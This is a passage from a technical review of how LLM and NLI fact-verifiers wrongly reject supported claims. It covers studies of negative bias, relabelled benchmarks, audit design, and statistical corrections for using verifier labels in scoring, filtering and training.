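| LLM | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

In one case, the question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT rejected both the statement that the answer was "yes" and the statement that it was "no", although one of them had to be right.

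These models date from 2023, and the questions were difficult, often requiring several steps of reasoning. The imbalance was smaller on BoolQ, an easier set of questions. Song and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by having each LLM first rewrite the text and the question in its own words. ChatGPT's false rejections fell from 47% to 38%, but GPT-4's rose from 26% to 45%. GPT-4 sometimes extracted no facts at all from the text, which left it with little evidence for the statement.

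A follow-up study looked at whether the models had reasoned their way to a negative conclusion or just preferred the word "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked the same questions in two formats. In one, the model answered "yes" or "no". In the other, it chose between two options that meant the same thing. For each format, they calculated:

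Δ = accuracy when the right answer is "no" − accuracy when the right answer is "yes"

They then defined negative bias as half the difference between the formats:

Negative bias = 0.5 × (Δ for yes/no − Δ for multiple choice)

Suppose a model in the yes/no format gets 85% of the "no" questions right and 65% of the "yes" questions, so Δ is 0.20. With multiple choice, it gets 78% and 72%, so Δ is 0.06. Its negative bias is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.06) = 0.07.

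The experiments covered GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight LLMs. In the first experiment, Δ was consistently smaller with multiple choice, so part of the preference for "no" came from the answer format. The bias was strongest on questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Adding a relevant text or allowing the answer "I don't know" generally reduced it, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. An LLM judge always has a relevant text, the abstract, so its bias should be weaker than on questions without a text.

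*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect of format. When the researchers changed neutral A/B questions in English into yes/no questions, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. They also asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. All but one of the models still answered "no" more often, even though this contradicted their other answers. The researchers had expected that LLMs might instead share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

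An easy change to try with an LLM judge is replacing "Does the abstract support this claim? Yes or no" with a choice between two full statements, "The abstract supports the claim" and "The abstract does not support the claim". In the 2025 study by Song and colleagues, a change of this kind reduced the bias and improved weighted F1.

Newer LLM judges can be strict even when they aren't asked a yes/no question. In March 2026, *DeepSciVerify* tested four LLMs on 565 claims from SCitance, a dataset based on SciFact. SCitance's claims are sentences in which one paper cites another. The LLMs read the cited paper's abstract and chose between "supports", "contradicts" and "not enough information". GPT-5.4 accepted 62% of the supported claims and labelled 33% "not enough information". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that label to 29% of the supported claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much older GPT-4 each accepted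 81%.

GPT-5.4's strictness helped it identify claims for which the abstract had too little information. It identified 81% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-4 and 56% for Claude. Gemini identified only 61%, so greater caution alone can't explain its errors. It mistook supported claims for claims that lacked evidence, and vice versa.

Adding the label "not enough information" also made the task harder. On a separate test set, GPT-5.4 had a Micro-F1 of 87.8 when it chose only between "supports" and "contradicts", and 74.4 with all three labels. Many of its errors were therefore about whether the abstract had enough evidence, which depends on how strict the standard is. Some of its rejections may be defensible, because citing sentences often contain details that the cited abstract leaves out.

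### Claims that have support outside the abstract

Rejecting an accurate claim is correct if only the full paper or another source supports it. Such claims are common in plain-language summaries, because writers add explanations for readers without medical training. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) examines 200 summaries of medical reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It assumes that all the content is accurate, because the reviews' own authors wrote both the summaries and the abstracts. Annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences compared the summaries' 2,740 sentences with the abstracts.

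Annotators classified 1,213 sentences (44%) as added explanations, such as that a bronchodilator is a drug that widens the airways. They found no matching text in the abstract for 66% of these, or about 800 sentences. A perfect verifier with only the abstracts would therefore reject about 29% of all the sentences, even though the rejected sentences are presumably accurate. Only 82 of the added explanations were definitions. Another 512 described methods or results, and many of those details probably came from the full reviews. The percentages are approximate, because pairs of annotators often disagreed about which sentences were additions (kappa 0.43).

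You and Guo built a checker that first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation. It compares simplifications with the abstract alone. For explanations, it also searches medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. The search can show that an explanation is accurate, but a sentence that passes only because of a textbook still lacks support in the abstract.

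Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, used LLMs to extract almost 20,000 facts from human and LLM summaries of cancer research. A panel of five LLMs then compared each fact with the title and abstract of the original paper. On average, these LLMs verified 88.9% of the facts in scientific summaries written by LLMs, but only 61.6% of those in plain-language summaries written by people.

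Stenzl and colleagues think the human writers added context for lay readers, which the study counts as unfaithful even if it is correct. When the same LLMs checked the facts against the summaries themselves, they verified between 92% and 99.5% of them, so they wrongly rejected few facts when the evidence was present in similar words.

But added context may not explain the whole gap. The human summaries were in plain language and the LLM summaries in scientific language, so differences in wording could have caused some additional false rejections. The two groups also summarised different papers. To find out how many of the rejections were correct, someone would have to look for each rejected fact in the abstract.

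*DeepSciVerify* shows how verdicts change when a system uses more of the paper than the abstract. GPT-5.4 first checks the claim against the abstract. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system searches the full paper for the two most relevant passages and gives them to GPT-4 with the abstract. On the test set of 91 claims, GPT-5.4 reached a verdict on 61 from the abstract alone, and 57 of those verdicts were correct. The other 30 claims went to GPT-4.

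| Result of the second stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| Changed to the correct verdict | 13 |
| Changed to a wrong verdict | 7 |
| Correctly remained "not enough information" | 9 |
| Wrongly remained "not enough information" | 1 |

The second stage therefore changed 20 of the 30 verdicts, or 22% of the verdicts on all 91 claims. The gold labels describe how each claim relates to the abstract, so in the 13 corrected cases, the abstract alone supported or contradicted the claim, and GPT-5.4 had missed it. The supported claims among those 13 were false rejections.

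The seven new errors are also ambiguous, because some of these claims may have evidence in the full paper but not in the abstract. In those cases, GPT-5.4 would have been right about the abstract and GPT-4 about the paper, but the scoring would still count the second verdict as an error.

Much of the improvement seems to come from changing the model. With GPT-5.4 in both stages, Micro-F1 rose from 74.4 with abstracts alone to 79.1. When GPT-4 replaced it in the second stage, the score reached 86.7. With GPT-4 in both stages, the score fell from 82.2 to 81.3. GPT-4 accepts more supported claims than GPT-5.4 and is also given the abstract in the second stage, so it could have corrected some verdicts without using the full paper. The test set is so small that a single claim changes the score by about one point.

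A verdict based on the full paper can't show that an earlier rejection based on the abstract was wrong. A system that uses both texts should keep a separate label for each. It won't always have both texts. *DeepSciVerify* found abstracts for 391 of the 412 papers cited in the dataset, but the full text of only 333.

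## How to tell whether a rejection was wrong

Showing that a rejection was wrong requires a more reliable judgement than the verifier's. That judgement usually comes from a person, but people make mistakes too, and they often disagree about the claims that are hard for verifiers. Estimates of how many rejections are wrong therefore depend heavily on how researchers recheck the rejected claims.

### Why a second verifier isn't enough

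The easiest check is to run a second model on the same claims, but the result depends on which model is the reference. On Goo and colleagues' 300 cited sentences, 79% of DeBERTa's rejections would be wrong if GPT-4o were the reference, and 45% of GPT-4o's would be wrong if DeBERTa were. Goo and colleagues say a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because the verifiers' consensus still isn't checked against known right answers. They recommend human labels instead.

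*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) compares a second verifier's rejections with human judgments. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim in the answers against passages from European clinical guidelines and marked 606 claims as refuted. The researchers re-read all 606 and found that 284 contained real errors and 235 were consistent with the guidelines.

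GPT-5.4 then checked the same 606 claims against the same passages. It refuted 113 of the 235 claims that were consistent with the guidelines, repeating almost half of the first verifier's mistakes. It also failed to refute 50 of the 284 real errors, perhaps partly because it had written the answers itself.

Repeated rejection doesn't prove that a claim is wrong either. Masimov and colleagues ran the first verifier with four ways of selecting passages. Of the distinct claims it refuted in all four set-ups, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those it refuted in only one.

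A score just below the threshold also doesn't show that a rejection was wrong. The NLI system of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues rejected one supported claim because it scored 0.517, below the threshold of 0.52. But the same system gave an unsupported claim a higher score, 0.551.

### Errors in the human labels

Most studies count a rejection as false if the benchmark's human annotators labeled the claim as supported. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked how reliable such labels are in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They took 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including SciFact and the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact. About half were labeled "attributable" (supported by the document) and half "not attributable".

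Reading every example would have taken too long, so the researchers used LLMs to find suspicious labels. Four LLMs judged each example and explained their verdicts. At least one of them disagreed with the human label in 40% of the examples. Three LLM judges then assessed the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness, and the researchers kept only the 344 examples in which all three judges approved.

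Two of the researchers read each of these examples, which took about four minutes apiece. They recorded whether the LLM's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable. At first they agreed on only 52% of the examples, so they reviewed 171 of them again.

| Final decision | Examples | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
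| The LLM was wrong | 68 | 20% |

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to make a cleaner benchmark, ClearFacts. The number of "attributable" examples rose from 876 to 897, while "not attributable" examples fell from 873 to 693, so the human label "not attributable" was the less reliable of the two. (The paper gives starting totals of 872 and 869, but its counts for the individual datasets add up to 876 and 873.)

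These totals imply that at least about 70 of the 117 corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable". A verifier that accepted those claims was right, but the benchmark had counted each acceptance as false. At most about 48 corrections went the other way, showing that rejections counted as false were correct. Wrong labels in these benchmarks therefore inflate false acceptances more than false rejections.

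The label counts changed much more in some datasets than in others. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the number of "not attributable" examples fell from 47 to 21. SciFact hardly changed, going from 45 supported and 45 unsupported claims to 42 and 47, with one ambiguous. The SciFact sample is small, but it suggests that bad labels are very unlikely to explain why DeBERTa rejected 103 of 137 supported SciFact claims in the test by Goo and colleagues.

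The 159 ambiguous examples form a separate set called GrayFacts. Seo and colleagues sorted them by the main cause of the ambiguity.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | An important word has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000 |
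| Other | 2.5% | |

Background knowledge and rounding account for 30% of these examples, and both also lead verifiers to reject claims. A written rule about what readers may infer or round would settle some of these cases in advance.

Cleaning the data also changed the ranking of the nine verifiers. On the original labels, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model came second with a macro-F1 of 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7. On ClearFacts, the cleaned dataset, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and fell to fifth, while o1 scored 85.4 and rose to second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first both times.

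But the selection method favoured LLMs. Seo and colleagues rechecked a label only if at least one of four LLMs had disputed it, so every correction agreed with at least one of those LLMs. If MiniCheck was right and all four LLMs shared the annotator's mistake, the label stayed wrong. The researchers left those four LLMs out of the ranking, but the other LLMs may well make similar judgements. Their finding that about 16% of the examples were mislabelled or ambiguous is also a minimum, because they did not recheck undisputed labels.

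### When readers can see the model's reasons

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found errors mostly in the opposite direction. They had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each LLM explained its verdict and quoted the first unsupported phrase it found. At least one LLM disagreed with the original human label for 15% to 17% of the summaries.

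Two of the researchers re-read all 41 disputed summaries from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval. They worked separately at first and agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval ones. Their published percentages imply that they changed the following labels.

| Original label | LLM's objection | Labels changed, QAGS-C | Labels changed, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the article | Found an unsupported phrase | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
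| Hallucinated | Found no unsupported phrase | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |
| Both | | 22 of 41 (54%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

The first row contains the LLMs' apparent false rejections. The readers decided that 72 of these 78 rejections were correct. Taken at face value, this would mean that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how often LLMs wrongly reject summaries.

That conclusion is doubtful because the two researchers could see the original label, both LLMs' reasons and the quoted phrases while re-reading. An LLM that found an error pointed to specific words, which an LLM that found none couldn't do, so reports of errors were probably more persuasive. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can influence readers, but measuring that influence would require a comparison group that read the same summaries without the explanations.

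The tie-break also favoured the LLMs' labels. If the two readers still disagreed after discussion, a vote decided the label, counting both readers, both LLMs and the original label. When both LLMs disagreed with the original label, one reader's agreement with them was therefore enough to overturn it.

Seo and colleagues re-read news summaries whose labels LLMs had disputed, and changed many from "unsupported" to "supported". Atasoy and colleagues also re-read disputed cases but mostly made the opposite change. They used a different procedure and let each reader apply a personal definition of hallucination. A second human reading is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the first.

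### Rejections that researchers re-read

Some researchers have re-examined their own checking systems' rejections. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, built an AI agent that writes software documentation. Before the agent saves a document, a DeBERTa model compares the document's claims with the documents for related parts of the program. A claim counts as a conflict if none of those documents entails it. The agent also grades the document, which passes if the average of the agent's score and the score from the DeBERTa check is high enough.

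Bae and colleagues inspected 29 documents that never passed, even after revision, and found no serious factual errors. In 18 of them, the wording differed too much from a related document, and the NLI model kept reporting conflicts. The other 11 failed because the agent's own grade stayed slightly too low.

These 18 documents described the code correctly, but not every NLI verdict on them was a false rejection. In one logged example, the agent wrote that a program was a library with no command-line commands. The NLI model found no support for this in a related document, which described only what the program was for. "Non-entailed" was the right label for that pair, and the mistake was to treat that label as a conflict.

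The 29 documents are also far from typical. For a separate test, three of the researchers labelled 50 randomly chosen documents. The precision, recall and accuracy they report imply that the system rejected 20 of these, only two of them wrongly. Judged only by the documents that never passed, the system's rejections would have looked worthless.

Comparable audits of claims generated from abstracts are hard to find. The closest is *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a system that extracts claims from scientific papers. Its developers compared the extracted claims with those marked by human annotators, and only 63% matched. The developers found that most of the rest were valid claims the annotators hadn't listed, but they don't give a count. They were also checking whether a sentence was a claim, not whether a text supported it.

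Incomplete annotations cause a similar problem in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Its verifier flagged 2,584 claims in LLM-written answers, but human annotators had marked a hallucination in only 1,035 of them, leaving 1,549 apparent false rejections. The annotators had highlighted unsupported phrases instead of judging each claim, and any claim without a highlight counted as supported. Some of the 1,549 may therefore be hallucinations that the annotators overlooked.

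### What re-reading only the rejections misses

Re-reading only the rejected claims takes less work and can catch false rejections, but it misses false acceptances, so it can overestimate the share of claims that are supported. In the batch of 960 supported and 40 unsupported claims, the verifier accepted 824 claims, eight of them wrongly, and rejected 144 supported ones. Perfect readers would restore those 144, bringing the number counted as supported to 968, or 96.8%, when the true figure is 96%.

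The same mistake is much larger when more of the claims are wrong. In the batch of 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims, readers would restore 75 claims and get a total of 600, or 60%, when the true figure is 50%. With perfect readers, the measured share of unsupported claims is:

Measured share = base rate × recall on unsupported claims

The example verifier catches 80% of unsupported claims, so the audit finds that 3.2% of claims in the first batch are unsupported instead of the true 4%, and 40% in the second instead of 50%. Re-reading the rejections gives the correct precision for "non-entailed", but it can't show how many unsupported claims the verifier accepted.

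In *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025), LLMs extracted 1,517 events from ten patients' case reports. A program that looked for matching words confirmed 1,352 of them, and the researchers read the other 165. They found no invented events among these, because the LLMs had only paraphrased the reports, expanded abbreviations or split up lists. But the researchers relied on the program for the other 1,352, and matching words can hide an error. For example, "fever" matches a report that the patient had no fever.

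Masimov and colleagues had a doctor review 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, in addition to the 606 it had refuted. They estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The verifier had accepted 14,274 claims, so the estimate implies about 452 errors, compared with 284 among the refuted claims. The interval for the number of accepted errors is 95 to 963, so it's likely but not certain that the verifier accepted more errors than it caught. The doctor judged whether the claims were clinically correct, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the guidelines supported them.

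Checking only the accepted claims cannot show how many correct claims were rejected. In *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering*, Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024) filtered LLM-written answers with two versions of AttrScore, keeping an answer only if both models accepted every sentence. This cut 1,386 answers to 669. Two people then read 300 sentences from the remaining answers along with their sources, and both agreed that the source supported the sentence in 94.3% of cases. This is good evidence that few unsupported sentences got through, but nobody re-read the 717 discarded answers, so the number of good answers among them is unknown.

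### How to run an audit

A sound audit starts with random samples of both accepted and rejected claims. Choosing only rejections that look wrong, or only claims that failed repeatedly, as with the 29 software documents, would exaggerate the number of false rejections.

If the same claim appears several times, readers should judge it once. Masimov and colleagues ran the verifier many times on the same questions, so their 606 refuted claims included only 160 distinct ones. The verifier had wrongly refuted 75 of these (47%). Treating all 606 as independent would make the margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

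The organiser should mix the accepted and rejected claims together and hide the verifier's labels, scores and explanations from the person judging them. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled their 80 claims without consulting the LLM's verdicts, and the doctor in the cardiology study saw no verdicts either. The verifier can still be used afterwards to catch careless mistakes, since it can no longer influence the first reading. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted results from papers, GPT-4 checked their work, and a person reviewed any disagreement.

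Readers judging a rejection need written rules about inference and rounding, and the whole abstract, even if the verifier saw only part of it. They should also record separately whether a claim is correct according to some other source. Masimov and colleagues found 50 refuted claims that were correct according to another source but that the guidelines neither supported nor contradicted, and 37 that followed a different version of the guidelines. Readers who could only choose "right" or "wrong" could easily have counted these as false rejections.

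Two people should read each claim independently. With one reader, as in Williams's study, we can't tell how much the results depend on that person's judgement. Even careful readers differ over small details. One source that Schimanski and colleagues used lists three components of working capital after "namely", while the LLM's sentence says the components "include" those three. One reader rejected the sentence because "include" suggests there could be others.

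Such cases are a good reason to allow the answer "unclear". The audit can then report two results, one counting the unclear claims as supported and one counting them as unsupported. These results can differ widely. In the 344 disputes Seo and colleagues examined, the LLM was right in 34% if no ambiguous cases count in its favour, and in 80% if all do.

The last step is to report an interval for each label. Suppose readers check 100 rejected and 100 accepted claims from the batch of 960 supported and 40 unsupported claims.

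| Sample | Unsupported claims found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rejected claims | 18 (18%) | 12% to 27% |
| 100 accepted claims | 1 (1%) | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 400 accepted claims | 4 (1%) | 0.4% to 2.5% |

The first row is enough to show that most rejections were wrong. The second row is much less informative, because a 5.4% error rate among the 824 accepted claims would mean about 45 errors, more than the total number of unsupported claims in the batch. Reading 400 accepted claims narrows the range considerably. Even if a sample of 100 claims contained no errors, the overall error rate could still be about 3%.

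A second verifier can reduce the amount of reading by showing where errors are likely. Masimov and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 check 300 accepted claims, of which it disputed 11. The doctor read all 11 and found three errors, then read 89 of the other 289 and found two. Simply dividing five errors by 100 claims would give 5%, but that overstates the error rate because the sample contains too many disputed claims. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 claims gives the correct estimate:

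(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2%

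## How to use the labels for scoring, filtering and training

The harm from false rejections depends on how the labels are used. In scoring, they make the measured rate of unsupported claims too high, but this can often be corrected. In filtering, they may only remove some good claims from the dataset. In training, the harm can last longer, because the LLM may learn to avoid whatever the verifier tends to reject.

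### Scoring LLMs by their rejected claims

The simplest way to score an LLM is to report the share of its claims that a verifier rejects. Godbole and Jia compared this share with the human labels for each system whose texts are in their benchmark. On the set of dialogue summaries where GPT-4 Turbo and a small MiniCheck model had almost the same balanced accuracy, annotators marked 18.6% of the best system's claims as unsupported. The lowest rate for any system was 6.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as the verifier and 29.7% with MiniCheck. The choice of verifier could therefore affect whether a researcher thinks the task is nearly solved or sees plenty of room for improvement.

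These errors have a larger effect when whole summaries are scored, because one rejected claim fails the summary. If a verifier wrongly rejects 15% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a summary with five claims, all supported, passes only 44% of the time. Annotators found unsupported claims in 37.5% of the best system's dialogue summaries. The lowest rate for any system was 19.2% when GPT-4 Turbo checked the claims and 58.7% when MiniCheck did.

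A verifier can also rank systems differently from human annotators. Annotators found unsupported claims in 49% of one system's summaries, the highest share among the six systems, but GPT-4 Turbo rated that system best. The gaps between the annotators' figures could be due to chance, so Godbole and Jia also tested each pair of systems for a statistically significant difference in claim error rates. They counted a verifier as wrong on a pair if it found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the human labels showed. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs on average, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model on 20%. No verifier found a significant difference in the opposite direction to the human labels.

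On the dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly found significant differences in five of the 15 pairs, while the human labels showed none. On a set of meeting summaries, the larger MiniCheck model missed all five differences that the human labels showed.

A verifier's two error rates depend on which LLM wrote the text, so it can rank LLMs incorrectly. If the rates were the same for every LLM, the ranking would usually be correct given enough claims. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4 Turbo as the verifier overestimated the lowest error rate among small LLMs by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An LLM that paraphrases more than others could also get a worse score without making more unsupported claims.

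### Correcting the share of rejected claims

A user who knows how often a verifier errs can work backwards from the share of claims it rejects. Let *f* be that share, *e* the share of supported claims it rejects, *s* the share of unsupported claims it catches, and *u* the unknown share of claims that are unsupported. Rejections come from both groups:

*f* = *us* + (1 − *u*)*e*

Subtracting *e* from both sides gives *f* − *e* = *u*(*s* − *e*), so:

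*u* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. In the batch of 960 supported and 40 unsupported claims, the verifier rejected 15% of the supported claims and 80% of the unsupported ones, or 17.6% of all claims. The formula gives (0.176 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.04, which matches the true share of unsupported claims, 4%.

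The estimate depends heavily on *e* when unsupported claims are rare. It would have been 10.9% if *e* had been set to 0.10 instead of 0.15, and negative if *e* had been set to 0.18. The denominator is Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With a J of 0.2, for example, an error of one point in *f* changes the estimate by five points.

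Measuring *e* precisely enough takes a lot of reading. Suppose readers check 100 supported claims and find that the verifier rejects 15. The 95% interval for *e* is 9% to 23%, so *u* could be anywhere from 0 to 12%, even if *f* and *s* are exactly right. Checking 1,000 supported claims, at the same rejection rate, narrows the range for *u* to between 0.4% and 7%. If readers instead labelled 1,000 random claims from the batch and found 40 unsupported, that count alone would give a narrower interval for *u*, 2.9% to 5.4%.

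The correction is therefore most attractive when the labels already exist and the user wants to apply them to new claims. *Bias and Uncertainty* notes that one labelled set can in principle serve for several LLMs if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, relies on a similar assumption. It used a judge to decide whether two items from different reviewers were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a labelled sample, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs.

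They calculated the margin of error by resampling the 82 papers 10,000 times and varying the judge's two error rates each time. Varying the rates is better than treating them as exact. But the labelled sample contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews, so they had to assume that the rates also held for those pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

### Using the verifier to refine a human count

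Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption about error rates. Readers label a random sample from the batch itself, and the verifier's labels on the other claims refine the readers' count. *Bias and Uncertainty* gives the formula for a version called PPI++. In plain terms:

Estimate = unsupported share in the sample + λ × (rejected share in the batch − rejected share in the sample)

The number λ controls how much the verifier's labels count, and the user chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

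Suppose a very large batch has the same mix as the worked example. Readers label 200 random claims and find that eight (4%) are unsupported. The verifier rejects 19% of this sample but only 17.6% of the whole batch, which suggests that unsupported claims are slightly overrepresented in the sample. The best λ for this verifier is about 0.17, so the estimated share of unsupported claims in the batch is 4% + 0.17 × (17.6% − 19%), or about 3.8%.

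λ is small because most of the verifier's rejections are wrong, so a few extra rejections are weak evidence of extra errors. The original form of the method sets λ to 1. That would give 2.6% here, and over many samples it would be less precise than ignoring the verifier.

Even with the best λ, the verifier improves the precision of the estimate in this batch only about as much as 13% more human labels would. If half the claims were unsupported, the gain would be equivalent to 73% more labels. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves the most reading when unsupported claims are common.

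### Tuning the threshold to get the total right

A user can also adjust the threshold until the verifier rejects the same share of a labelled set as the human readers did. False rejections and false acceptances then cancel out in the total, although individual labels may still be wrong.

Godbole and Jia compared this with the correction formula, using the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model on texts from six LLMs. They used labelled texts from one LLM to set the threshold or measure the error rates, then estimated the share of unsupported claims for the other five. They repeated this with each LLM's texts as the labelled set, and the table shows the average error in percentage points.

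| Texts | No correction | Correction formula | Threshold that matches the human total | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of older news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the human total worked best on all four sets of texts. The formula made the estimates worse on three of them, because error rates measured on one LLM's texts didn't apply to the others'. It did worst when the labelled texts came from GPT-3.5, with an average error of 65.6 points on the older news. GPT-3.5 made the fewest unsupported claims, too few for a good estimate of the verifier's error rates, so Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the best LLM.

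Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on every set. This threshold may be sensible for comparing verifiers, but it doesn't make the number of wrongly accepted claims equal to the number of wrongly rejected ones.

Matching the total works at only one base rate, because only there do the supported claims that are rejected offset the unsupported ones that are missed. Suppose the matched threshold rejects 2% of supported claims and 52% of unsupported ones. If 4% of an LLM's claims are unsupported, the verifier rejects 4% of all its claims, which is the correct total. For a worse LLM with 20% unsupported claims, it rejects only 12%. The safest approach is to label a random sample from every LLM in the comparison and use the verifier only to refine the results.

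### Filtering a dataset

False rejections matter less if claims are easy to generate and the user only needs a clean set. In the worked example, keeping only the 824 accepted claims cuts the share of unsupported claims from 4% to 1%. This discards 144 supported claims, which an LLM could replace within minutes. The filter is much less suitable if each claim is valuable, as in a summary of side effects, where one missing finding could mislead a reader.

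*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs prefer to cite documents in English. The test needed statements with correct citations, and losing a few good statements would only make the sample smaller, so strict filtering made sense. OpenAI's o3 wrote short reports from English documents that averaged 77 words, with a citation for each statement. Three LLM judges then chose the document that best supported each statement, and the researchers kept the statement if at least two judges chose the cited document. Of those statements, they used only the ones that a multilingual DeBERTa model classified as entailed by the document.

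The first stage kept about 90% of the statements and the second kept about 96%, leaving 792. If the 96% is a share of the statements that passed the first stage, the NLI model removed only about 32. This high acceptance rate is further evidence that NLI models are much less strict with LLM-written text than DeBERTa was on SciFact.

Ki and colleagues also had six people rate 60 statements on a scale from 1 (not at all supported) to 5 (definitely supported). The 30 statements that passed both stages averaged 4.15, while the 30 that failed at least one averaged 2.49. The filter clearly separated better statements from worse ones, but an average of 2.49 suggests that at least some of the rejected statements had partial support. The ratings don't show which stage rejected them.

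Filtering with a verifier shrinks the set of supported claims and also skews it towards copied wording, because verifiers accept close copies of the source more readily than paraphrases. Suppose half of the supported claims are near-copies and half are paraphrases, and a verifier accepts 98% of the copies and 72% of the paraphrases. It accepts 85% of supported claims overall, and the share of copies rises from 50% to 58%. A much stricter verifier might accept 45% of the copies and 5% of the paraphrases, so 90% of the remaining supported claims would be copies. That dataset would contain very few examples of plain-language writing for an LLM to learn from.

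In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), MiniCheck gave its highest average faithfulness scores to extractive summaries, which copy passages from the source, but abstractive summaries, which an LLM writes in its own words, were closer to the reference answers. Keeping only the summaries with the highest MiniCheck scores would favour copying. Part of this preference may be justified, because a copied sentence is less likely to distort the source. To see how much a filter has shifted a dataset towards copying, a developer can compare the claims' average ROUGE-2 precision before and after filtering, then read some of the rejected paraphrases.

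A filter also becomes less reliable if the LLM can keep trying until a claim passes. *Herald* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language that computers can check. One LLM translated the Lean version back into ordinary language, and another compared the result with the original statement. A translation was counted as successful if any of 128 attempts passed both this comparison and a check by the Lean compiler.

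Error rates measured on first attempts don't apply when a system makes many attempts and keeps the one that passes. If a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported claims and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of accepting at least one of ten unsupported attempts. In practice, the chance is probably lower, because an LLM's attempts often resemble each other and the verifier may reject the same mistake every time.

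### Using entailment as a reward

An entailment score can also guide an LLM directly. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) describes a system that searches through possible answers and uses an NLI model to reward the promising ones. If an answer has *L* sentences c₁ to c_L, and the evidence consists of passages dₖ, its reward is:

R = (1/L) × the sum over all sentences cₗ of max over k of [w₁P(entailment | dₖ, cₗ) + w₂P(neutral | dₖ, cₗ) + w₃P(contradiction | dₖ, cₗ)]

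The developers give contradictions a large negative weight, but the formula weakens this penalty by using only the highest-scoring passage for each sentence. Suppose the weights are 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −5 for contradiction. If one passage contradicts a sentence and another is irrelevant to it, their scores are about −5 and 0. The formula uses the 0, so the contradiction is not penalized. A sentence copied from a passage scores close to 1, so copying is the easiest way to get a high reward.

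This system uses the reward to choose an answer and doesn't change the LLM. Training an LLM on such a reward would carry the same incentive into everything it writes later. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) note that even leading automatic metrics can penalise accurate summaries, and that using a single metric as a reward can make training unstable.

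One training method uses metric scores only to choose between summaries. A model writes two very similar summaries of the same text, for example by keeping the two most probable versions it finds. Two metrics then score both summaries. One is Laban and colleagues' NLI-based system with a trained layer for combining scores. The other measures how similar a summary is to other text by comparing numerical representations of their sentences. The method keeps the pair only if both metrics score the same summary higher, and trains the model to make that summary more probable than the other.

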